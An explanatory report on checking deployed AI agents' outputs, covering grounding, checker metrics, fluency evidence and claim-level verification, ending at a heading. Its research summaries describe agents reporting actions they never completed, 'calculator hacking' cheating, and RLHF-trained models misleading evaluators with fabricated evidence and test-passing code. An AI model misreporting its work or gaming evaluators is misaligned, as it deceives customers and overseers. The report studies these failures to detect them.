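# Checking the outputs of deployed AI agents: grounding, unstated assumptions, calibration and the evidence on fluency

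## What is checked in a live AI system, and against what?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and acts through tools such as searches, database calls or code. Agents write software, answer customers and issue refunds. When an agent finishes a task, a person or a program has to accept the result or hold it back, usually before anyone knows whether it is right. A live check tests one output at that moment, in real use, without a correct answer to compare it with.

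The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses a working definition of any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls in its sample. Customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few percent at most.

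### One run, from request to report

In a hypothetical case, a customer tells an online shop that a jacket does not fit and asks for a refund. The shop's agent looks up the account, finds a $240 order, opens the returns policy and calls the payment system's refund function. It then replies that it has issued a $240 refund, which will arrive within five days.

The customer's message is the request. The agent then takes a series of steps, and *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes out what to do next, calls a tool, and receives whatever the tool returns. In the refund step, the action is a call with an order number and an amount, and the observation is the payment system's response. The surrounding software, not the agent, logs every call and its result, and this log is the execution record.

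The output is everything the run delivers, which here means both the reply and the refund. The work report is the part of the reply where the agent describes what it did. The model writes this report the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in the process ensures that it matches the log.

The reply contains several claims, meaning statements that someone could check one at a time. They could check whether the policy document says five days, and whether the refund call succeeded and was for $240. The reply also assumes, without saying so, that this was the order the customer meant. If the customer bought two jackets last month, the agent has picked one without mentioning it. It also matters how sure the agent should be about any of this.

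Errors can enter at any point in the run. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, survey the research and sort agents' errors into five types by the stage where they arise, with eighteen causes behind them. A refund could go wrong at each stage:

- reasoning: the agent takes a vague complaint for a refund request;
- execution: it puts the wrong order number into the call;
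- perception: it misreads the payment system's response;
- memorization: it carries over a detail from an earlier conversation;
- communication: one agent passes a garbled case to another.

In the survey's model, an agent never directly observes the true state of the outside world. It works from an estimate that it updates after each observation, so an early mistake affects every later step.

This makes errors hard to trace. Liu and colleagues had human annotators label 693 runs and mark, in each faulty one, the earliest step that would have fixed the result if corrected. The best of 13 models identified that step in 41.1% of cases. For errors in tool use, five leading proprietary models averaged 11.6%. Liu and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by dropping every run on which four AI judges agreed, so ordinary runs should be somewhat easier. The annotators initially agreed on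 the step only 77.9% of the time.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test agents before release on tasks with known answers, but a customer's request has no known answer to check against. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because the correct labels are often late, expensive or unobtainable once a system is in use. For example, the shop can't find out whether "five days" was right until the sixth day, and then only if the customer writes back.

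A good average score does not show that a single output is correct either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models on the same tasks five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever they could change it. Outcomes still differed from run to run. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. In their simulated customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

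Deployed agents also meet unfamiliar subjects and odd phrasings, and according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), an average score on the test set does not directly predict performance on any of them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that test evidence expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. If the shop edits its returns policy on Monday, last week's scores come from a system that used the old policy.

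OpenAI has made its pre-release tests much more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The method is useful and clearly improves on hand-picked test prompts, but even a perfect forecast of the misbehaviour rate would not identify which responses are bad.

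The timing of checks also varies. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant, whose suggestions a person reviews before they take effect, with a customer-service agent, whose output is the final action. It is uncertain how common the unreviewed kind is. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, 0.8% of a million calls would still be about 8,000, and Claude classified the calls without being able to see the customers' wider systems.

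Timing also limits what a check can achieve. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, sort checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. A check before the refund call can still stop a payment on the wrong order, while a check afterwards can only trigger a repair. Computer scientists have long used checks during execution, known as runtime verification, in which a monitor compares a running program's behaviour with written rules. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers runtime verification a natural fit for language models, because their opaque and partly random workings make formal proof before release impractical.

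### What an output can be compared with

Every live check needs something to hold the output against. For the refund there are five candidates, and each has its own blind spot.

**Supplied documents.** The returns policy can confirm or contradict "within five days". It is no help at all on whether a refund took place.

If an agent says it issued a refund, a checker can look in the **execution record** for the refund call, the amount and the response. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a set of simulated phone calls for testing voice agents, found fourteen cases in which an agent said it had completed an action without any supporting tool evidence, and four in which the claim contradicted the result the tool had returned. The judge could spot these mismatches only because it read the record alongside the conversation.

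**The state of the outside system.** The record contains what the payment system replied, which can differ from what it did. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways for the two to come apart:

- the server carries out the action, but the connection times out before the response gets back;
- the action succeeds, but an immediate look at the database still returns the old state;
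- only part of a compound action goes through, sometimes under a success code;
- another process changes the data first, so that an action which looked valid fails.

Timeouts are especially risky for refunds. If a $240 refund goes through but the call times out, the agent receives an error and tries again, and the customer gets $480. The paper's remedy is a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the outside system if the action worked. The software tests it by reading the data before any retry. Here the postcondition would be that a refund exists, belongs to this order and is for $240. Testing only whether a refund exists would also accept one for $24. The test can also return "unknown" when an update may not be visible yet. Somebody has to write a postcondition for each kind of task, because the software cannot infer it from the call.

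Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that reported a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. The execution record is still needed alongside the database because, as *VAmoS Bench* points out, a final snapshot cannot show whether the agent disclosed protected information or took a forbidden route on the way.

**The request.** A $240 refund can be consistent with the policy, the log and the payment system and still be for the wrong jacket. Only a comparison with the customer's own words shows what the agent added. The agent's choice of order is an unstated assumption because the request doesn't specify the order, the output depends on it, and another choice could have been reasonable.

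If 950 of an agent's last 1,000 refund reports proved right, 95% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next one is right. Past outcomes can't verify that particular refund, but they are the standard for checking calibration, which is how closely the probabilities an agent states match how often it turns out to be right.

### Grounding and factuality

A claim is grounded if the material given to the system, or the record of what the system did, supports it. A claim is factual if it is true, whether or not that material or record supports it. The two properties often coincide and are easy to confuse.

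Suppose the policy document gives five days for refunds, but the shop has since changed banks and refunds now take ten. If the agent writes "within five days", its claim is grounded but false. A grounding check will correctly pass it, because the claim matches the document and the error is in the document. Now suppose the document gives an outdated figure of ten days, refunds actually take five, and the agent ignores the document and writes "five" out of general habit. The claim is true but ungrounded. The customer gets the right answer this time, but an agent that disregards the shop's policy may give a wrong one next time.

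Pan and colleagues give a more serious example of the outdated-document problem. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, but no single component appears to have failed.

A test that records only whether answers are correct cannot distinguish these cases. For this reason, *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geography questions, labels each claim separately for source and correctness.

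Researchers use "hallucination" both for output that conflicts with real-world facts and for output that contradicts the supplied input or contains something invented beyond it. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) calls the first factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word, once used for text that its input didn't support, came to cover almost anything fluent and wrong. A vendor's claim to detect 90% of hallucinations therefore means little until the buyer knows what the vendor compared the outputs with.

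In live use, grounding is usually more practical to check than truth, because a checker can consult the document and the log but cannot yet know, for example, what will happen with next week's bank transfer. However, a grounding check can be no more reliable than the documents it uses.

### How to score a checker

A checker is anything that marks outputs as suspect. It can be a rule, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that assesses another model's output. To score a checker, someone has to establish which outputs in a batch were correct. Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 refund replies and finds that 100 were wrong. Its checker had flagged 170 replies, of which 80 were wrong and 90 were correct.

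| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all replies that are wrong, before any check | 10% |
| Caught errors | wrong replies that the checker flagged | 80 |
| False alarms | right replies that the checker flagged | 90, or 10% of the 900 right ones |
| Recall | caught errors as a share of all errors | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Precision | caught errors as a share of all flags | 80 of 170 = 47% |
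| Balanced accuracy | average of the share of wrong replies flagged (80%) and of right replies passed (90%) | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall); macro-F1 averages it over the wrong replies (0.59) and the right ones (0.94) | 0.76 |

The table omits plain accuracy because a checker that never flags anything would score 90% on it. This checker scored 89%, judging 890 of the 1,000 replies correctly. The checker that never flags anything would score only 50% on balanced accuracy and 0.47 on macro-F1.

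Many checkers produce a score instead of a flag. AUROC measures how well such scores rank outputs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right replies score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold the shop sets for flagging a reply, which is a matter of costs.

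When a checker moves from a benchmark into use, the base rate of errors deserves the most suspicion. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong replies and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, its precision is 47%. If the agent improves until only 10 are wrong, the same checker catches 8 errors and raises 99 false alarms. Its recall and balanced accuracy are unchanged, but its precision falls to about 7%, so a reviewer has to open about thirteen flagged replies to find one real error. Benchmarks tend to have a much higher share of errors. In *AgentHallu*, 443 of the 693 runs were faulty, so a checker that flagged every run would have been right 64% of the time. GPT-5, one of the strongest models in that test, scored 70.6%.

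## Is a fluent answer more likely to be correct?

A busy reader can judge a reply by the quality of its writing, which is faster than comparing it with documents, logs and the customer's request. If well-written replies were right more often, readers could use this to check every output with no extra work.

Across models of very different ability, better prose tends to go with better content. Within the output of one capable model, the link appears to be very weak, because nearly everything the model writes reads well, including its mistakes. Clumsy prose and contradictions are better clues to an error, but they appear in only a few of the wrong answers.

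### Fluency, tone, length and relevance

People often use "fluent" to cover four different properties of a text. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, although the payment system rejected the refund call. An editor could change any of the four properties in that reply, and it would be just as false.

| Property | What it is | A change that leaves the false reply false |
|---|---|---|
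| Fluency | how smoothly and naturally the text reads | "Refund is issue for you" becomes "I have issued your refund" |
| Assertive tone | how certain the wording sounds | "should have gone through" becomes "has definitely gone through" |
| Length | how many words there are | one sentence grows into a paragraph about card refunds |
| Relevance | how directly the text addresses the request | a passage about exchanges gives way to one about the refund |

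Researchers can measure these properties one at a time. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a judge model to compare the fluency of two texts. The judge's instructions are to consider grammar, coherence and naturalness, and to ignore accuracy, topic and persuasiveness. Relevance has separate instructions. To isolate tone, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gave 129 people pairs of texts that expressed the same scientific finding, one by a human and one by a language model, and asked which sounded more confident.

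In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators assessed several models' answers over three rounds and frequently confused correctness, relevance, groundedness and consistency. They relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

### Why training can improve the writing and not the truth

A language model can learn to write very well long before it becomes a reliable source of facts. It first learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Almost every sentence in that text helps it learn grammar and normal phrasing, but very few bear on any particular fact, and none can show whether a payment went through this morning.

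Developers then usually train the model on human feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward in this process. The developer wants to reward correct outputs, but people reward the outputs they approve of, often after a quick look. The model trains on a third, automatic reward that imitates human approval, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Any weakness in people's judgment passes into the automatic reward, and the model can exploit it. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

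A rater can judge an answer's fluency, tone, length and relevance by reading it, but usually has to look something up to tell whether it is true. If raters skip that step, a model can gain approval by improving only the qualities they can see.

This problem comes from what the training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

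### What studies of AI outputs have found

The best-known evidence dates from early 2023, when AI search engines were new. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four such products. The queries included old Google searches, fresh questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 for fluency and for perceived usefulness. They then opened the cited pages and judged whether they supported the response.

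Fluency averaged 4.48 and usefulness 4.50, but the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall). Only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision).

| Search engine | Fluency | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
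| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Bing Chat had the lowest ratings for its prose and the most accurate citations, while YouChat had the highest ratings and the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and citation precision, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. This figure can be reproduced from the four product averages in the table, so it compares products and does not show that the more useful-looking answers from any one product had worse citations. The same table gives a correlation of about −0.84 between fluency and precision, which is too weak to rule out chance with only four points.

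The researchers attribute the pattern to copying. Bing Chat often copied text from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate even when the text didn't answer the question. When asked what drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The audit checked whether sentences were supported by their citations, not whether they were true, so some unsupported sentences may have been correct.

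Evidence on individual answers is more useful for live checks, and the largest recent set of such evidence concerns relevance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 737 free-text legal questions to 15 models that had no web access or other tools. Judge models scored all 11,055 answers for relevance, meaning how directly they addressed the question, and for correctness against an expert's reference answer. The models' average relevance ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 out of 1, but none averaged above 0.45 for correctness.

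Across all the answers, the correlation between relevance and correctness was 0.08, so relevance was close to useless for predicting whether an answer was right. Within a single model's answers, the correlation averaged 0.10. Across the 15 models' averages it was −0.46, so models that gave more relevant answers tended to be less correct. That result is suggestive at most, because a correlation at least that strong would appear about 8% of the time if there were no real relationship.

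The paper discusses this result under the heading "Fluency does not imply correctness", but the result is based on a measure of relevance. The paper also includes readability scores, which are closer to a measure of fluency and are based on features such as sentence and word length. These scores had no reliable link with correctness across models after adjusting for answer length.

The measured correlation of 0.08 between relevance and correctness is probably a little too low. Nearly all the answers were relevant, which left little variation to compare with correctness. The correctness scores for single answers were also noisy. A second scoring method ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but the two methods correlated at only 0.56 on individual answers. Still, the true correlation between relevance and correctness would have to be several times higher for relevance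 to be much use as a check.

Longer answers, by contrast, were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.21 across answers and 0.78 across models. This doesn't mean that padding an answer makes it more correct. Stronger models wrote more, and the scoring method gives credit for each correct point, so a long answer has more chances to earn credit.

Writing can also get worse while the content stays accurate. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn small, structured sets of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a relative of Czech with around 25,000 speakers. A judge model separately rated the sentences' faithfulness to the facts and their fluency, each from 1 to 5.

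In Upper Sorbian, the two largest models scored 4.85 for faithfulness but only 3.53 for fluency. The gap was 1.32, compared with 0.54 in English. Screening those texts by prose quality would have rejected many accurate ones. The exact fluency levels are uncertain, because the judge was about half a point stricter than human annotators and its strictness varied by language. The smallest models scored 1.43 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian, although this partly reflects penalties for writing in the wrong language.

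The same study contains the best evidence for trusting fluency. Across all four languages, the nine models' average scores for fluency and faithfulness correlate at about 0.7, mainly because the weakest models tend to be poor at both. But there are large exceptions, such as Tiny Aya and Gemma 4 31B, which had almost the same fluency (3.74 and 3.76) but very different faithfulness (3.66 and 4.94). So fluency can help to rule out a very weak model, but it is a poor way to choose among the rest.

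None of these studies correlates fluency itself with correctness across individual answers from a single strong model, which is the comparison a team with one deployed agent would most want.

### How well readers spot wrong answers

Even if the text contains few clues to whether an answer is correct, readers might pick up on them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people, most with no expertise in the subjects, to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right.

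When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so most of the models' useful information about errors did not reach readers.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, one of the three models, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at judging whether they were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

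The models in those experiments are old, but readers do not seem to have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers that carried a high or low confidence indicator. Right answers received an average rating of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell about three times as much as it rose when they learned that an answer was right.

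Source links helped readers more than explanations did in a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the study, 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the assistant's right answers from 67% to 78%, but also raised agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding source links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%.

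In that experiment, people who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Kim and colleagues warn that the result is probably due to their choice of questions, and that the questions' difficulty may limit how far the findings generalize. The links also had less effect than they could have, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

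Training a model on readers' approval makes the problem worse. Wen and colleagues compared two small models before and after such training, one on questions about long passages and the other on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run. The training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

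The researchers then looked only at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one version of the training and from 47% to 70% under another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

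Training changed the wrong answers differently in the two tasks. In question answering, wrong arguments became smoother and more consistent. The untrained model might start by defending option A and finish by defending option B, which revealed the error, while the trained model defended one option throughout and backed it with more convincing fabricated evidence. In programming, the outputs became less readable. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, but they passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

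This is a good reason to distinguish persuasion from fluency. A model under pressure to win approval will tend to produce whatever its evaluators reward, which may not be good prose. The models studied were small and are now outdated, so the exact figures should not be applied to current systems, but the incentive exists wherever winning approval is easier than being correct. Similarly, a plausible patch can reassure a software reviewer, and a confident closing line can sway a judge model.

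Making readers trust every answer a little less does not make them better at identifying the wrong ones. Participants in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) who saw structured risk warnings trusted AI health information less, at 2.73 out of 5 against 3.13 for those who saw none. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence. Its 26 participants reported lower trust, but how much they relied on the answers did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change.

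### The psychology of easy reading

Psychologists studied a related effect long before chatbots existed. They use "processing fluency" to mean how easy a text feels to read, which is different from how well it is written. For example, a well-written sentence has low processing fluency if it is printed in pale yellow, because it is hard to read.

*Processing of veracity cues* describes a classic experiment by Reber and Schwarz, in which people judged whether statements printed in black or yellow on a white background were true. They rated the black statements, which were easier to read, as true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. They rated the yellow ones as true at chance level. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the usual explanation, which is that people have learned from experience that statements that are easy to process are more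 likely to be true.

That lesson would have some basis. In five experiments with 712 participants, *Truth feels easy* found that statements people knew to be true felt easier to process than ones they knew to be false. This is of little help to someone checking an AI answer, who usually doesn't know beforehand whether it is true.

The effect of print colour now looks doubtful. In the two online studies reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. A meta-analysis in the same paper, which combined these studies with the published ones, also casts doubt on how robust the effect is. The evidence for an effect of repetition is much stronger. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, people reliably judge repeated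 statements true more often than new ones, while results for visual contrast are mixed.

If this work carries over to AI output, repetition is a more serious worry than polish. When an agent mentions the completed refund in the opening, summary and sign-off of its reply, the customer reads the same unverified claim three times. It may also be difficult to train people not to believe a claim more because it is repeated. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) used colour contrast to teach participants to associate ease of reading with falsehood, and found that the lesson did not carry over to repetition.

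### When the wording does reveal an error

Sometimes the text alone is good evidence of an error, most clearly when it contradicts itself. If a reply gives the customer's total refund as $240 in one place and $204 in another, at least one figure is wrong, and a reader can tell without opening the log.

Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. On this tiny set, using contradictions to detect wrong answers would have had perfect precision and 25% recall. Even that may overstate how well the test works, because the researchers had asked the model to explain why the wrong answer was correct, and a model may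 produce more contradictions when it has to justify an answer it would not have given.

Readers only partly used contradictions as a clue that an answer was wrong. They agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Software could check for contradictions more thoroughly than people. However, Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training on approval removes contradictions from wrong answers, so this check may catch fewer errors as models become more persuasive.

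Hedges such as "I'm not sure" are informative if they match the model's actual chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations in unsure, somewhat sure and sure versions. They then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a system that always hedges this way. With these responses, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the multiple-choice tasks, though, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it.

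A hedge that is only polite or habitual doesn't help the customer judge whether an answer is correct. A missing hedge doesn't help either, because the customer can't tell whether it reflects high confidence or just the agent's usual style.

Awkward prose can also be a sign that a search did not find a direct answer. In the 2023 search-engine audit, fluency was lowest, at 4.36, on questions whose answers required combining entries from a table, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. When the retrieved pages held related facts but no direct answer, the engines often joined those facts into stilted prose.

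Awkward prose can be evidence of an error even when smooth prose is little evidence of correctness. Suppose that 900 of the shop's 1,000 refund replies are right, and that 98% of the right replies and 95% of the wrong ones read smoothly. Then 95 of the 977 smooth replies are wrong, an error rate of 9.7%, which is barely below the 10% for all replies. Only 23 replies read awkwardly, and 5 of them (22%) are wrong. An awkward reply is therefore about twice as likely to be wrong as an average one, but a reviewer who opened only the awkward replies would miss 95 of the 100 errors.

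The shop can reasonably send a reply for review if it contradicts itself or is clumsier than the agent's usual writing. It should not let a reply skip the comparison with the execution record just because it reads well. Each language also needs its own standard for clumsiness. If the agent starts serving customers in Upper Sorbian, most of its accurate replies may look clumsy, and a rule based on English prose would flag them.

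## How does a grounding check against source documents work?

Most grounding checks against documents split the reply into claims, look for evidence on each one, and combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the shop's agent writes, "I've refunded $240. Your jacket was inside our 30-day return window, the money goes back to your original card within five days, and return postage is free." The window, the card and the five days match the returns policy. But under that policy, customers pay for return postage unless the item is faulty, and the only problem with this jacket is that it doesn't fit.

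### Splitting the reply into claims

A language model usually splits the reply into claims, and here it should find five: the $240 refund, the 30-day window, the original card, the five days and the free postage. The checker should compare the refund claim with the execution record instead of the policy, or it will flag every refund reply the agent writes.

Deciding how finely to split a sentence into claims is hard. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the splitter keeps only "France has a population of 64.5 million", the checker may compare it with a figure for another year or a larger territory. Keeping everything in one claim means that a wrong year causes the whole claim to fail, even if the population figure is correct. TriQua stores a core statement with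 separate qualifiers and checks each part, so with a wrong year this sentence would score two out of three instead of zero.

Splitting can also change the meaning. If the agent had correctly written that postage is free for faulty items, and the splitter dropped the condition, the policy would contradict a claim the agent never made. Any claim the splitter misses goes unchecked. HallDetect, a checker presented in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), extracts at most ten claims, so it may leave some claims in a long reply unexamined.

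A splitter can hide an error in the answer by correcting it while extracting the claims. To prevent this, HallDetect instructs the model to copy claims exactly as written, however implausible they are. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead shows the splitter only the answer, so the source documents can't influence how it words the claims.

Each claim must also make sense by itself. A checker can't verify "It will arrive within five days" if "it" is undefined, so many systems rewrite such sentences, a step known as decontextualization. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to do this on seven datasets, changing between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Exact copying of claims makes this step harder. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns separated from their nouns as HallDetect's main bottleneck, because they lead to false contradictions.

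Some sentences can't be rewritten to stand alone because the context doesn't settle what they mean. If the reply mentions both a refund and a replacement jacket, "it" could refer to either. Claimify, the extraction method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies sentences with this kind of ambiguity. The extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also allows the result "Cannot be decontextualized". The shop needs a rule for these sentences, since silently passing them would leave the agent's vaguest statements unchecked.

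### Finding the relevant passages

A checker can read a one-page policy in full. With longer sources, it usually searches for relevant passages or cuts the text into chunks, and either method can separate pieces of evidence that belong together.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a subscription service. The answer being checked is that verified new users can get a one-time, seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence in the source limits the extension to free trials, the next limits eligibility to new users who verify their identity, and the last sets the length at seven days. If the checker looks at two sentences at a time, no pair contains all the evidence, so the claim looks unsupported even though it is correct.

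A passage can also support a claim that the rest of the document undermines. The shop's policy might promise refunds within five days in its opening paragraph but allow ten days for gift cards on page six. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label, "undercutter", for evidence that supports a claim on its own but fails once the checker considers the context or a missing condition.

Checking against several documents can also let outdated claims through. *MiniCheck* assumes that one document is enough to validate any supported claim, and it passes a claim if at least one document supports it. If the shop leaves last year's policy in the folder, the agent's reply can pass by matching the old rules, even if the new ones contradict it.

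Errors in these early steps carry over into the final verdict. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting a claim into smaller ones helps only when each smaller claim has its own matching evidence and is judged reliably. Otherwise, splitting may do more harm than good.

### Judging each claim

The checker now compares the claim with its evidence and gives one of three verdicts: the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't address it. The policy contradicts the claim that "return postage is free". If the agent had also promised a $10 voucher that the policy never mentions, that claim would be baseless.

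Some checkers don't distinguish claims that contradict the source from claims that have no basis in it. *MiniCheck* returns only "supported" or "unsupported", partly because contradictions were rare in its test data. The shop should hold the reply in both cases, but the distinction matters to whoever reviews it. The reviewer can check a contradiction by reading the policy sentence that conflicts with the claim, but can confirm that a claim is baseless only by searching the whole policy.

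A sentence can fail a grounding check even if most of it is right. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary states that some airlines blame weather and labor problems they consider beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the original interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. One of the four smaller facts in the summary, that experts reject the weather excuse, is therefore wrong.

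Changes of certainty are also easy to miss. If refunds *usually* arrive within five days under the policy, and the agent promises that they will, its claim is stronger than the source, although nearly all the words match. Yu and colleagues report that their checker sometimes treats a hedged source and a firmer restatement as equivalent. The checker can also flag faithful answers when the source repeats or contradicts itself.

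### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the checker gives the four policy claims these scores, where 1 means full support:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The shop accepts returns within 30 days | 0.97 |
| The refund goes to the original card | 0.94 |
| The refund arrives within five days | 0.91 |
| Return postage is free | 0.12 |

The shop holds any reply that scores below 0.7. The mean of the four scores is 0.735, so the reply passes and the customer gets a false promise about postage. The minimum is 0.12, so the shop would hold the reply if it used the minimum instead. A low score pulls down the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores' product, more than it pulls down the ordinary mean. The geometric mean here is 0.56, so the shop would hold the reply under that rule too.

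A false claim lowers the average less in a longer reply. If nine claims score 0.94 and the same false one scores 0.12, the mean rises to 0.86. The agent could therefore raise its score by adding correct but unnecessary statements.

Taking the minimum has the opposite problem. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will hold 19% of flawless replies with four claims and 40% of those with ten. Even so, the minimum is the better starting point for refund replies, because a customer who acts on a single false promise can lose money.

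Some evidence supports judging an answer by its worst part. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scored answers by their lowest sentence score and by their average sentence score. With the largest scoring model, the lowest score was better than the average at identifying answers with unsupported content on two of three benchmarks, with no clear difference on the third.

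Commercial and academic systems use both approaches. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product in *Deepchecks*. The product extracts statements, retrieves passages for each one, classifies whether the passages support it, and combines the results with "a dedicated averaging method". RT4CHART flags the whole answer if even one claim is contradicted or baseless.

The choice of rule also affects how much the threshold matters. According to *MiniCheck*, most checkers give single claims scores near the ends of their range, so moving the threshold slightly has little effect. When scores are averaged, a small move can change the result. If three claims score near 1 and one scores near 0, the average is about 0.75, so the reply passes at a threshold of 0.7 but fails at 0.8.

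### The main designs

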